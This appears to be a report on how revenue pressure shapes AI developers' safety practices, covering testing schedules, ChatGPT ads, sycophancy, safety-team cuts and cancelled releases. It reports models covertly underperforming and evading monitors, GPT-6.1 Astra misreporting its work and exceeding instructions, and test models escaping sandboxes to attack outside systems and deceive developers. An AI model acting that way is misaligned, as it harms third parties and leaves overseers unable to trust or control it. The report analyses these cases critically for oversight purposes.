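OpenAI published system cards, its reports on testing and safeguards, for GPT-5.4 Thinking on March 5, 2026, and GPT-5.5 on April 23. GPT-5.6 followed in late June and GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with roughly seven to ten weeks between releases. At that pace, giving each model six months of testing would have meant testing about three at a time.

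Yet outside testers have gained deeper access since the Financial Times report. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called its evaluation of GPT-5 "a big step forward". OpenAI answered a checklist of questions to help METR judge whether the results were misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also received the model's raw written reasoning and a version with its restrictions removed. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 began with a limited release to trusted partners at the US government's request, and that testing continued during that period.

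OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, the first time it had given any model that rating. OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model, isolated it more strictly from other systems, and monitored its actions and written reasoning. The company released Astra to a small group of organizations before making it widely available.

Several outside groups tested it:

- Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hard hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.
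- Four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and it said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

The UK institute's comment is the clearest public sign that outside testers still felt short of time in 2026. The institute was also testing one of Astra's most worrying features. OpenAI's tests showed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, OpenAI's monitors often missed the deception. OpenAI acknowledged that it probably could not reliably catch a model covertly underperforming, so a longer series of ordinary tests might not have settled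 the matter.

The 2025 framework had a stricter rule for Critical models, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In its account of Astra, OpenAI described a two-week pause in certain training after an earlier security incident, delays to parts of Astra's development, and smaller-scale work that continued under tighter controls. These measures slowed development, but they were not clearly the complete halt that the 2025 text required. OpenAI had said it expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical, so a later version may have changed the rule.

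GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on September 22. OpenAI rated both High in cybersecurity and biology and used the same safeguards as for the matching GPT-5.6 models. It skipped the Critical biology tests for Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High biology test. That saved time, but it assumed that a model with lower scores on the easier tests would also score lower on the harder ones.

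OpenAI released GPT-6.2 after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, and no comparable account of GPT-6.2's testing time appears to be public. Astra's results are a poor substitute because a new version can have different abilities and weaknesses.

### What outsiders cannot check

The UK institute did not give a number of days in its published comments on Astra. Without each group's start and finish dates, outsiders cannot tell whether testing has become shorter since 2025 or testers now do more in the same time. They also cannot see which tests OpenAI considered and dropped, or whether its leadership overruled the Safety Advisory Group.

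Outside evaluators cannot always publish what they learn. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR takes no payment for these evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it free access to their models. An evaluator that publishes harsh criticism might lose that access.

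Anthropic promises that outside reviewers of its risk reports may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. However, it is required to arrange such a review only when a report both covers highly capable models and leaves out important information.

Companies have good reasons to keep some test results private, such as instructions for a cyberattack, but those reasons hardly apply to the dates when testers received a model and finished their work.

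## Advertising, engagement and riskier products

A developer that needs revenue can change what it sells as well as how long it tests. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI brought advertising to ChatGPT, set targets for its number of daily users, and began selling its models' hacking capabilities to organizations that want to defend themselves. Advertising and usage targets give a company a reason to train a model that people like and return to, even if a different model might serve them better.

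### From "last resort" to a $3 billion business

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the company did not rely on ads or try to make people use ChatGPT more. Because OpenAI was short of chips, he said, "we'd love it if they use it less", according to remarks published by Rappler. He did not rule ads out, but in 2024 he called them a "last resort" and described ads combined with AI as "uniquely unsettling". By mid-2025 he was "not totally against" them, according to Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman's ChatGPT pivot*, and OpenAI was already forecasting $1 billion in 2026 from "free user monetization" in an internal document.

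OpenAI announced plans for ads on January 16, 2026 and began showing them in the United States on February 9. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) linked the reversal to internal forecasts of a $14 billion loss that year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026) reported a compatible explanation from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, who said the company needed a strong business model to bring AI to people who cannot pay for it.

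Annualized ad revenue reached $100 million within two months and $1 billion by the end of August. Friar said it was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (November 30), according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last figure extrapolates from sales on one of the busiest online shopping days of the year and is still only about 6% of OpenAI's total revenue, as the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 noted in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026).

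OpenAI told investors to expect much more. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported forecasts of $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2030. Judging by the annualized figures, actual ad sales in 2026 will probably be closer to $1 billion. The 2030 forecast also assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, compared with 1.2 billion now. Per weekly user, that means:

now: $3 billion ÷ 1.2 billion = $2.50 a year

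2030: $100 billion ÷ 2.75 billion ≈ $36 a year

The number of users would slightly more than double, while ad revenue per user would have to rise about fourteenfold. OpenAI would have to show more ads, charge more for them or make them much better at selling things.

### OpenAI's rules for ads, and a resignation

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Clearly labeled ads would appear below the answer, and only for adults on the free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI would keep them away from topics such as health and politics. It also promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and to put user trust and experience ahead of revenue.

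According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the current topic, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. Advertisers cannot read users' conversations. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

By August, most ChatGPT ad campaigns used bids based on clicks or on outcomes such as sales, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI therefore has a growing financial interest in what users do after they read an answer. It also planned "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, which could make ads harder to tell apart from answers. OpenAI said its measures of user trust had stayed strong, but it chose those measures itself and gave no figures.

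Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day the ads began. In a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next, she wrote that she did not consider ads unethical and expected the first ones to follow the rules. She worried about later ones because the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited Facebook as a precedent, since it once let users vote on policy changes and gradually dropped such commitments as it came to depend on ads. She thought ChatGPT's ads could be more manipulative because people had told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, believing it had no ulterior motive.

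Hitzig argued that OpenAI did not have to choose between running ads and limiting its product to the rich. Business customers could pay a surcharge to support free users, as US phone companies pay into a fund for rural service. If OpenAI kept ads, an independent board could have binding power over its use of personal data. Users could also put their data under the control of a cooperative with a legal duty to them.

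So far OpenAI has kept the ad labels and the stated separation between ads and answers, as Hitzig expected of the first version. But ten months is a short test, and her prediction is about what happens when ads bring in far more than their current 6% of OpenAI's revenue. At that level, the company has had little to gain from breaking the rules.

### How a model learns to flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It can arise without anyone intending it. After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it imitate good answers and then uses reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of answer that score well. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In simplified form:

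score = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user approval

Here w is the weight on user approval. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main reward but only 0.5 on approval, because the user is disappointed. A flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.95 on approval.

| Weight on user approval | Score of the honest answer | Score of the flattering answer |
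|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.78 |

With these invented numbers, training favors flattery once approval counts for more than 40% of the score.

Before fully releasing a new version of a model, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. If people return more often to a flattering version and the company releases whichever version they use most, it selects for flattery even if training never rewarded usage.

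Some users may come to depend on a chatbot that always agrees with them. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* described two studies in which heavy use of ChatGPT was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence, though most users treated it as an ordinary tool. The association could arise because lonely people use chatbots more. OpenAI later estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures do not measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse.

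### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made the problem worse in some cases.

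The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release the update because users had responded well.

OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and changed its standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a release even when user tests looked good.

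OpenAI did not say it wanted the update to raise revenue, and ChatGPT had no ads at the time. The episode is better evidence of how training on approval goes wrong than of a company sacrificing safety for money. But OpenAI's managers also trusted signs of popularity over their own testers, and a company under pressure to grow has more reason to make that mistake.

### Usage targets and adult content in late 2025

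The best evidence of such pressure is a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees described the message, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Turley wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. PPC Land reported that OpenAI issued a "code red" on December 2, which put the whole company's resources into improving ChatGPT.

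Consumer technology companies often set targets for daily users, and a chatbot developer can meet one by making answers faster or more accurate. These accounts don't show that OpenAI made its model more flattering to meet its target. But in the message, Turley treated a safer personality as a commercial problem, whereas in 2023 Altman wished people would use ChatGPT less.

That October OpenAI also decided to allow erotica for adults. It announced the decision before hearing from a new council of outside experts, which it said it would ask how erotica might affect users' well-being. The change may not have been about money, since adults have good reasons to object when a company decides what they may read. When OpenAI listed its main sources of revenue in August 2026, it named advertising, subscriptions, business products and fees from developers, and did not mention adult content separately.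 The decision is therefore evidence of what OpenAI was willing to offer while it was trying to raise usage, but only weak evidence that erotica became an important product.

OpenAI did give up GPT-4o, a popular but troublesome product. When GPT-5 replaced it in 2025, users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, according to Futurism's *What Obsession?*. OpenAI then announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026, despite further protests. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, perhaps 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate, so the decision cost OpenAI little.

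### What paying customers reward

Subscriptions and business sales may give a developer better incentives than advertising does. Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT brings in no more revenue by talking to it longer, and the extra computing costs OpenAI money. With ads, each additional conversation is another chance to earn revenue. Businesses also have reason to value accuracy over flattery. If a coding agent reports that broken software works, the customer will find out and may switch to a rival.

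Much of the industry's revenue now comes from businesses. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that they supplied most of the company's sales, Landymore reported. Anthropic, which depends even more on business customers, used a Super Bowl commercial to promise that its chatbot Claude would stay free of ads.

Developers that charge users still have a financial incentive to please them. A subscriber who has grown attached to a model is less likely to cancel, and the users who persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o were subscribers. Business customers reward developers only for the kinds of safety they can see.

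Ads could also help fund free access. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), which leaves some 1.1 billion weekly users who pay nothing. Hitzig accepted that ads could keep powerful AI from going only to those who can afford it, when the best subscriptions cost $200 or more a month. But ad revenue is still far below the cost of free access. Even $3 billion a year in ad revenue would have covered only two-fifths of OpenAI's $7.5 billion "cost of revenue" in 2025, and OpenAI now has many more users to serve.

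In December 2026 Brockman told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would replace the number of users as the company's most important measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, reported that staff should weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it and plan around six months instead of two years. Discounting counts future money for less the longer it takes to arrive:

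value today = future revenue ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

OpenAI's discount rate is not public. If it were 50% a year, $100 million arriving in six months would be worth $82 million today, and the same sum arriving in two years would be worth $44 million. Research that prevents a rare accident in 2029 would be valued at close to zero unless someone estimated the sales it protected.

By December, OpenAI had made revenue its main business measure, although it had promised in January to put users' trust ahead of revenue. The change could reduce the pressure to keep people chatting, since a free user who brings in no money no longer counts as a success. It could also increase the pressure to show that user more ads. Brockman told staff to resist pressures that would hinder OpenAI's mission, and he made exceptions for long-term work such as drug development.

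### Selling cybersecurity

Cybersecurity products seem both profitable and good for safety. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them before an attacker uses them, and companies will pay for that. OpenAI sells such products through its Daybreak program, which Forlini describes as a major focus. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* identifies OpenAI's president as the driving force behind that focus.

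Frontier models are useful for cybersecurity defense. For *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) spoke to company founders who were already using them for this purpose. One had partly replaced expensive outside consultants. Another said that continuous security checks, once too expensive to be worthwhile, had become worth the cost. Dotan and colleagues also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic needed new sources of growth before going public, because some large customers were watching their spending on coding tools more closely.

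A model finds a software flaw in the same way whether its user wants to repair it or exploit it. OpenAI's safety framework classifies skill at cyberattacks as a danger to measure and contain, but once the company sells that skill, it also has a commercial reason to improve it. Public fear of AI hacking, which the developers' own models help to create, also helps sales.

A developer can limit the danger by choosing its customers, and Axios reported that OpenAI planned to offer an early cybersecurity product to only a small set of partners. But revenue grows with the number of customers, and so does the chance of a leak. Suppose each customer has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access. The chance of at least one such failure is:

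1 − 0.999^(number of customers)

That comes to about 5% with 50 customers and more than 99% with 5,000. Better monitoring would lower the risk per customer, and a single leak would not necessarily cause a disaster. Still, a developer short of money will find it hard to limit a profitable product to 50 buyers. Developers sometimes give up revenue by refusing sales, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms.

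Whether wider sales do more good than harm depends largely on timing. If attackers will soon get similar models elsewhere, defenders gain from having them first. They gain less if they take months to install patches, and a hospital running old software may not be able to afford the product at all. One founder told Dotan and colleagues that many of the flaws these tools were fixing came from older systems, and the journalists inferred that demand might fall once companies had fixed those flaws. A developer that relied on the income would then have more reason to sell to customers it once considered too risky.

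### Whether harm to users predicts catastrophe

A chatbot that feeds someone's delusions can do terrible harm, but this is a different problem from a model that helps make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it had separate tests for weapons and cyberattack risks, which applied to potentially frontier models, and personality problems could not formally block a release. The episode is therefore little direct evidence of how well OpenAI tests for weapons risks.

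One argument for a connection is that the same managers make both kinds of decision. If they release a chatbot over their testers' doubts because the numbers look good, they may do the same with a more dangerous model. A second, technical argument is that a model trained to win approval learns to seem right to the people who judge it. This produces flattery in a chatbot, but in a future model doing safety research that its supervisors cannot fully check, it could produce convincing reports that experiments worked when they did not.

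Harms to users are often visible, so developers fix them. OpenAI started withdrawing the GPT-4o update three days after completing its release. Nobody would notice a missing test for biological weapons so quickly, so a developer can have a good record with consumers and still neglect less visible risks.

The record for 2025 and 2026 does not fit well with the idea that commercial pressure to please users predicts weak protection against catastrophe. OpenAI did release the sycophantic update in April 2025, the same month that testers complained of having only days to work. But in 2026 it expanded advertising while adding safeguards to its most dangerous model and giving some outside testers deeper access. Anthropic refused to run ads, yet two weeks after they appeared in ChatGPT, it dropped its commitment to pause.

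A developer's business model looks like a poor guide to how it handles catastrophic risk, though two companies are too few to settle the question. How a developer treats its own testers may be a better guide. OpenAI promised after April 2025 that its testers' doubts could stop a launch, and outsiders could judge that promise if the company published how often those doubts had stopped one.

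## Cuts to safety staff and computing

Testers can delay a launch only if the developer employs enough of them and gives them chips. Safety work is easy to cut when a company needs to save money. It brings in little revenue in the short term, and its successes are hard to see because a year without an accident may be due to good research or luck. It also uses chips and engineers that the company could use for its products.

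### Competition for chips and engineers

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing as "a single, fungible pool" divided among research, serving customers and internal use. Anthropic added that demand for computing had historically exceeded its capacity. When every chip is busy, a safety experiment takes computing time away from training a new model or answering paying users, even at a company with plenty of cash.

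As the hidden-quality model predicts, some safety work is better protected from cuts than the rest. Many businesses would refuse to buy a model without filters that block requests for malware. Other safety work is research on future risks, such as how to supervise an AI system that understands its work better than its supervisors do. A developer could stop this research for a year without losing a customer.

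A safeguard can also be expensive and still survive because the company cannot work without it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It then expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to its new, more secure systems, while much of its other work on Astra waited. (Alignment means making AI systems behave as their developers intend.)

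How much harm a cut would do depends on how quickly extra computing produces useful safety research. Gan's model assumes that half of what a developer learns about safety needs no dedicated computing, because it comes from things like studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety's share of computing ÷ 5%)

In the model, halving safety's share from 5% to 2.5% slows learning by about 15%, and doubling it to 10% speeds learning up by about 21%. Nobody has measured these returns, so the percentages are only illustrations. The model's result on timing is more useful. Safety knowledge gained early reduces every later risk, so a cut made now does more damage than an equal cut made later.

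### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Several large technology firms cut their responsible-AI teams, which look for problems such as bias in AI products, and their trust-and-safety teams, which deal with abuse on their platforms. Most of these employees did not work on catastrophic risks, so the layoffs are only indirect evidence about research on those risks.

Twitter was under the most financial strain. Elon Musk's purchase in October 2022 left it with about $13 billion of new debt, and within days it laid off about half its staff. Musk said the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Twitter eliminated the team that studied bias in its algorithms, but Yoel Roth, its head of trust and safety, said his department had lost only about 15% of its staff, with front-line moderators affected least. These cuts are roughly what one would expect if managers protect the work that users and advertisers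 notice.

Australia's online safety regulator reported that X, formerly Twitter, cut about 30% of its trust-and-safety staff, including 80% of the engineers among them, between Elon Musk's purchase of the company and May 2023. Musk also wanted looser moderation, so money was probably not the only reason.

Meta had less need to save money. In September 2022 it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms from new products. Meta said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company. Its quarterly revenue had just fallen for the first time, but it was still making billions in profit each quarter. It laid off 11,000 people that November. A year later, when profits were rising fast, it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI, probably because of what it wanted to build rather than to save money.

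Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023 as part of 10,000 layoffs. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and only about seven after a reorganization in October 2022. Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting about the reorganization, in which a Microsoft vice president told the team that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft replied that it still had an Office of Responsible AI and had increased the number of people doing responsible AI work across the company. Microsoft had earned more than $70 billion in profit in its previous financial year, so the hurry to release products explains the closure better than a lack of money does.

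### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to use 20% of the computing it had secured by then on this problem over four years.

The promise did not cover computing that OpenAI bought later. Suppose it had secured 100 units a year for the next four years, and its total computing then doubled annually:

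| Year | Total computing | Promised to Superalignment | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 3 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 4 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |

In this example, OpenAI could keep its promise in full while giving the problem about 5% of its computing over the four years.

It apparently fell short even of that. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that Superalignment had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI had also never set a clear method for calculating the 20%. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

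OpenAI had promised the computing over four years, so a slow start alone would not have broken the promise. But OpenAI dissolved the team that same month, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining members into other research (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the promised computing it eventually used for this research.

Lack of cash is an unlikely cause, since OpenAI had recently secured a large investment from Microsoft. Lack of chips is more plausible, because the Superalignment team had to compete for them with ChatGPT and the training of new models. Personal conflict may also have contributed. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. Leike attributed the problem to OpenAI's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

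### Later changes to OpenAI's safety teams

Superalignment was the first of several teams that OpenAI closed or reorganized. The table draws on TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Its information on Mission Alignment's staff comes from *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

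| Date | What OpenAI did | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Closed Superalignment | Both leaders resigned, and the remaining members joined other research teams |
| October 2024 | Closed AGI Readiness, which advised on preparing for such systems | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| February 2026 | Closed Mission Alignment after 16 months | OpenAI gave the members other roles, and the leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" |
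| July 2026 | Put safety and research under one executive, Mia Glaese | Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left |

OpenAI lost more safety researchers to resignations than the table suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, estimated in Fortune (2024) that about 16 of roughly 30 staff working on AGI safety remained. The others had resigned individually, so this was not a budget cut, although a company can save money by not replacing people who leave. Some continued the same work elsewhere, including Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who both went to Anthropic.

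Brundage said he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry, reasons that had little to do with money. OpenAI said it made the July 2026 merger so that safety staff could help shape models from the start. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told employees that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team has less power to delay a product when it reports to the head of research.

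The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe, at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected its story and described the only change as Dylan Scandinaro leaving his role as the team's head. He moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

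In both accounts, separate people handle biological and cybersecurity risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) argues that spreading the work could put risk assessment closer to the engineers who can fix problems, since a central team's warnings are easy to ignore. But spreading the work could also leave nobody with a view of all the risks together, and make it harder to tell who should have stopped a dangerous model.

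Among the OpenAI cases, the reported changes to Preparedness have the closest link to money. OpenAI described the reorganization as streamlining, according to TNW, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and OpenAI had closed its video app, Sora. However, nobody in Preparedness appears to have lost a job, so the savings would have been small. The changes also did not stop OpenAI from slowing work on Astra in August.

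### How much computing goes to safety

Closing a safety team does not necessarily reduce the amount of safety work, and adding safety staff may achieve little if they cannot get chips. Figures for safety's share of the budget would be more informative, but very few have been published.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12%. The two categories may overlap because AI systems can also do safety research.

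The 6% excludes the computing Anthropic used to serve customers. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers made up at most 27–38% of its spending on computing. If research and development used about two thirds of the total, safety would have received about 4% of all Anthropic's computing. This estimate is rough because it combines one week's use of chips with spending over a longer period.

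That 4% is close to the average of about 5% in the earlier example where OpenAI keeps its promise, even though 6% and 20% look far apart. OpenAI's 20% of monitored computing in 2026 is a different measure and excludes alignment research. By contrast, Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers called in 2024 for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

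The share of computing spent on safety can understate a company's safety effort, because some safety researchers mostly read model outputs or work on theory and need few chips. It can also overstate that effort, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a developer that wants a better figure could count more of that training as safety work. One week is also a short sample, especially if a large experiment started or finished during it.

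Anthropic published the figure after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. It argued that computing is among the easiest parts of AI research to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises that outside evaluators working inside the company will monitor such figures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published comparable shares, and none of the three seems to report what share of its staff or total spending goes to safety.

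Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every developer log each job its chips run and the job's purpose, then publish the totals. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, the error could exceed safety's estimated share of Anthropic's total computing. Their method would be better at detecting a large shift away from building more capable models than a small cut to safety research.

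### Anthropic moves model-builders to safety work

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no end date. Most came from the teams that train its models and run them for users. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that on November 30 Anthropic delayed training its next model and announced that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

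Anthropic would have paid these engineers anyway, so the main drawback of transferring them is slower progress on its models. The transfer is also easy to reverse, because they can return to their old teams if the company later needs a better product quickly.

Anthropic could afford that cost because it had large reserves. It announced the larger transfer 11 days after its shares began trading, when it no longer needed to attract buyers for the offering. The transfer is therefore an example of what a rich developer can do when its leaders want more safety work, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it ran short of money.

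In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, writing earlier, thought the company's documents for investors played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Amodei also presented Anthropic's recent steps as showing its belief in the laws he was proposing, and the company was facing public criticism from safety researchers. It may therefore have had several reasons for moving the staff.

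Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But rumors that weekend of a breakthrough in using the company's AI to defeat encryption may have encouraged some buyers.

Much of the new work will also help Anthropic's business, because better security protects its models from theft and better safeguards make them easier to sell. How much the transfer adds to research on future risks depends on how many of the staff work on alignment and how many chips they get.

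## Releases cancelled and training delayed for safety

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both repeatedly held models back or stopped training them, citing safety. These decisions suggest that a revenue shortfall does not simply push developers to release models sooner.

| When (2026) | Developer | What it did | Reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Kept its Mythos-class models from general release | Weak safeguards against cyberattacks |
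| Summer | OpenAI | Paused certain training for two weeks and delayed parts of Astra | A security incident |
| Summer | Anthropic | Paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| By late September | OpenAI | Suspended the training that lets its most capable models use tools | Its agents had broken into outside systems |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in tests of honesty and obedience |
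| Autumn | Anthropic | Paused general release of new frontier models | Weak filters against misuse |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | A higher standard for security and alignment |

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, a month after GPT-6 Astra. It was meant to run ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and to handle harder tasks with less human help. In tests, the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. It would also go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. These faults are worse together, because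 a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is hard to catch.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and describing its work. She gave no scores in these statements, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short.

OpenAI seems to have made the decision alone, without an order from any regulator. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it promised that bad behavior could block a launch even when a model was otherwise ready, and the cancellation looks like OpenAI keeping that promise. It looks less like an application of OpenAI's safety framework, because honesty is not one of the catastrophic risks the framework covers.

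Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation a day before DevDay, its conference for software developers, and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

Still, OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel. Businesses would soon have noticed a coding agent that lied about its work, and OpenAI could have lost customers. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6 Astra, which had similar faults. Withdrawing a model already on sale would have reduced its existing revenue, while cancelling a new one only reduced the sales it hoped to make. On the day of the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra had made unauthorized attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and sent them malicious code. The model often seemed to suspect that it was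 in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

OpenAI's suspension of tool training may have been a bigger sacrifice than the cancelled launch. During this training, a model practices running code, browsing websites and operating other software, and has the most opportunity to reach systems outside its test environment. In June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health portal. Businesses pay for agents largely because they can use tools, so a long suspension would hold back the products OpenAI most needs to sell.

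### Whether the missing release hurt OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, the first two months in which it could have been selling GPT-6.1 Astra had it not cancelled the release. Press reports mainly attribute the flat revenue to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, the model OpenAI released instead. Any link to the cancellation is an inference from the timing.

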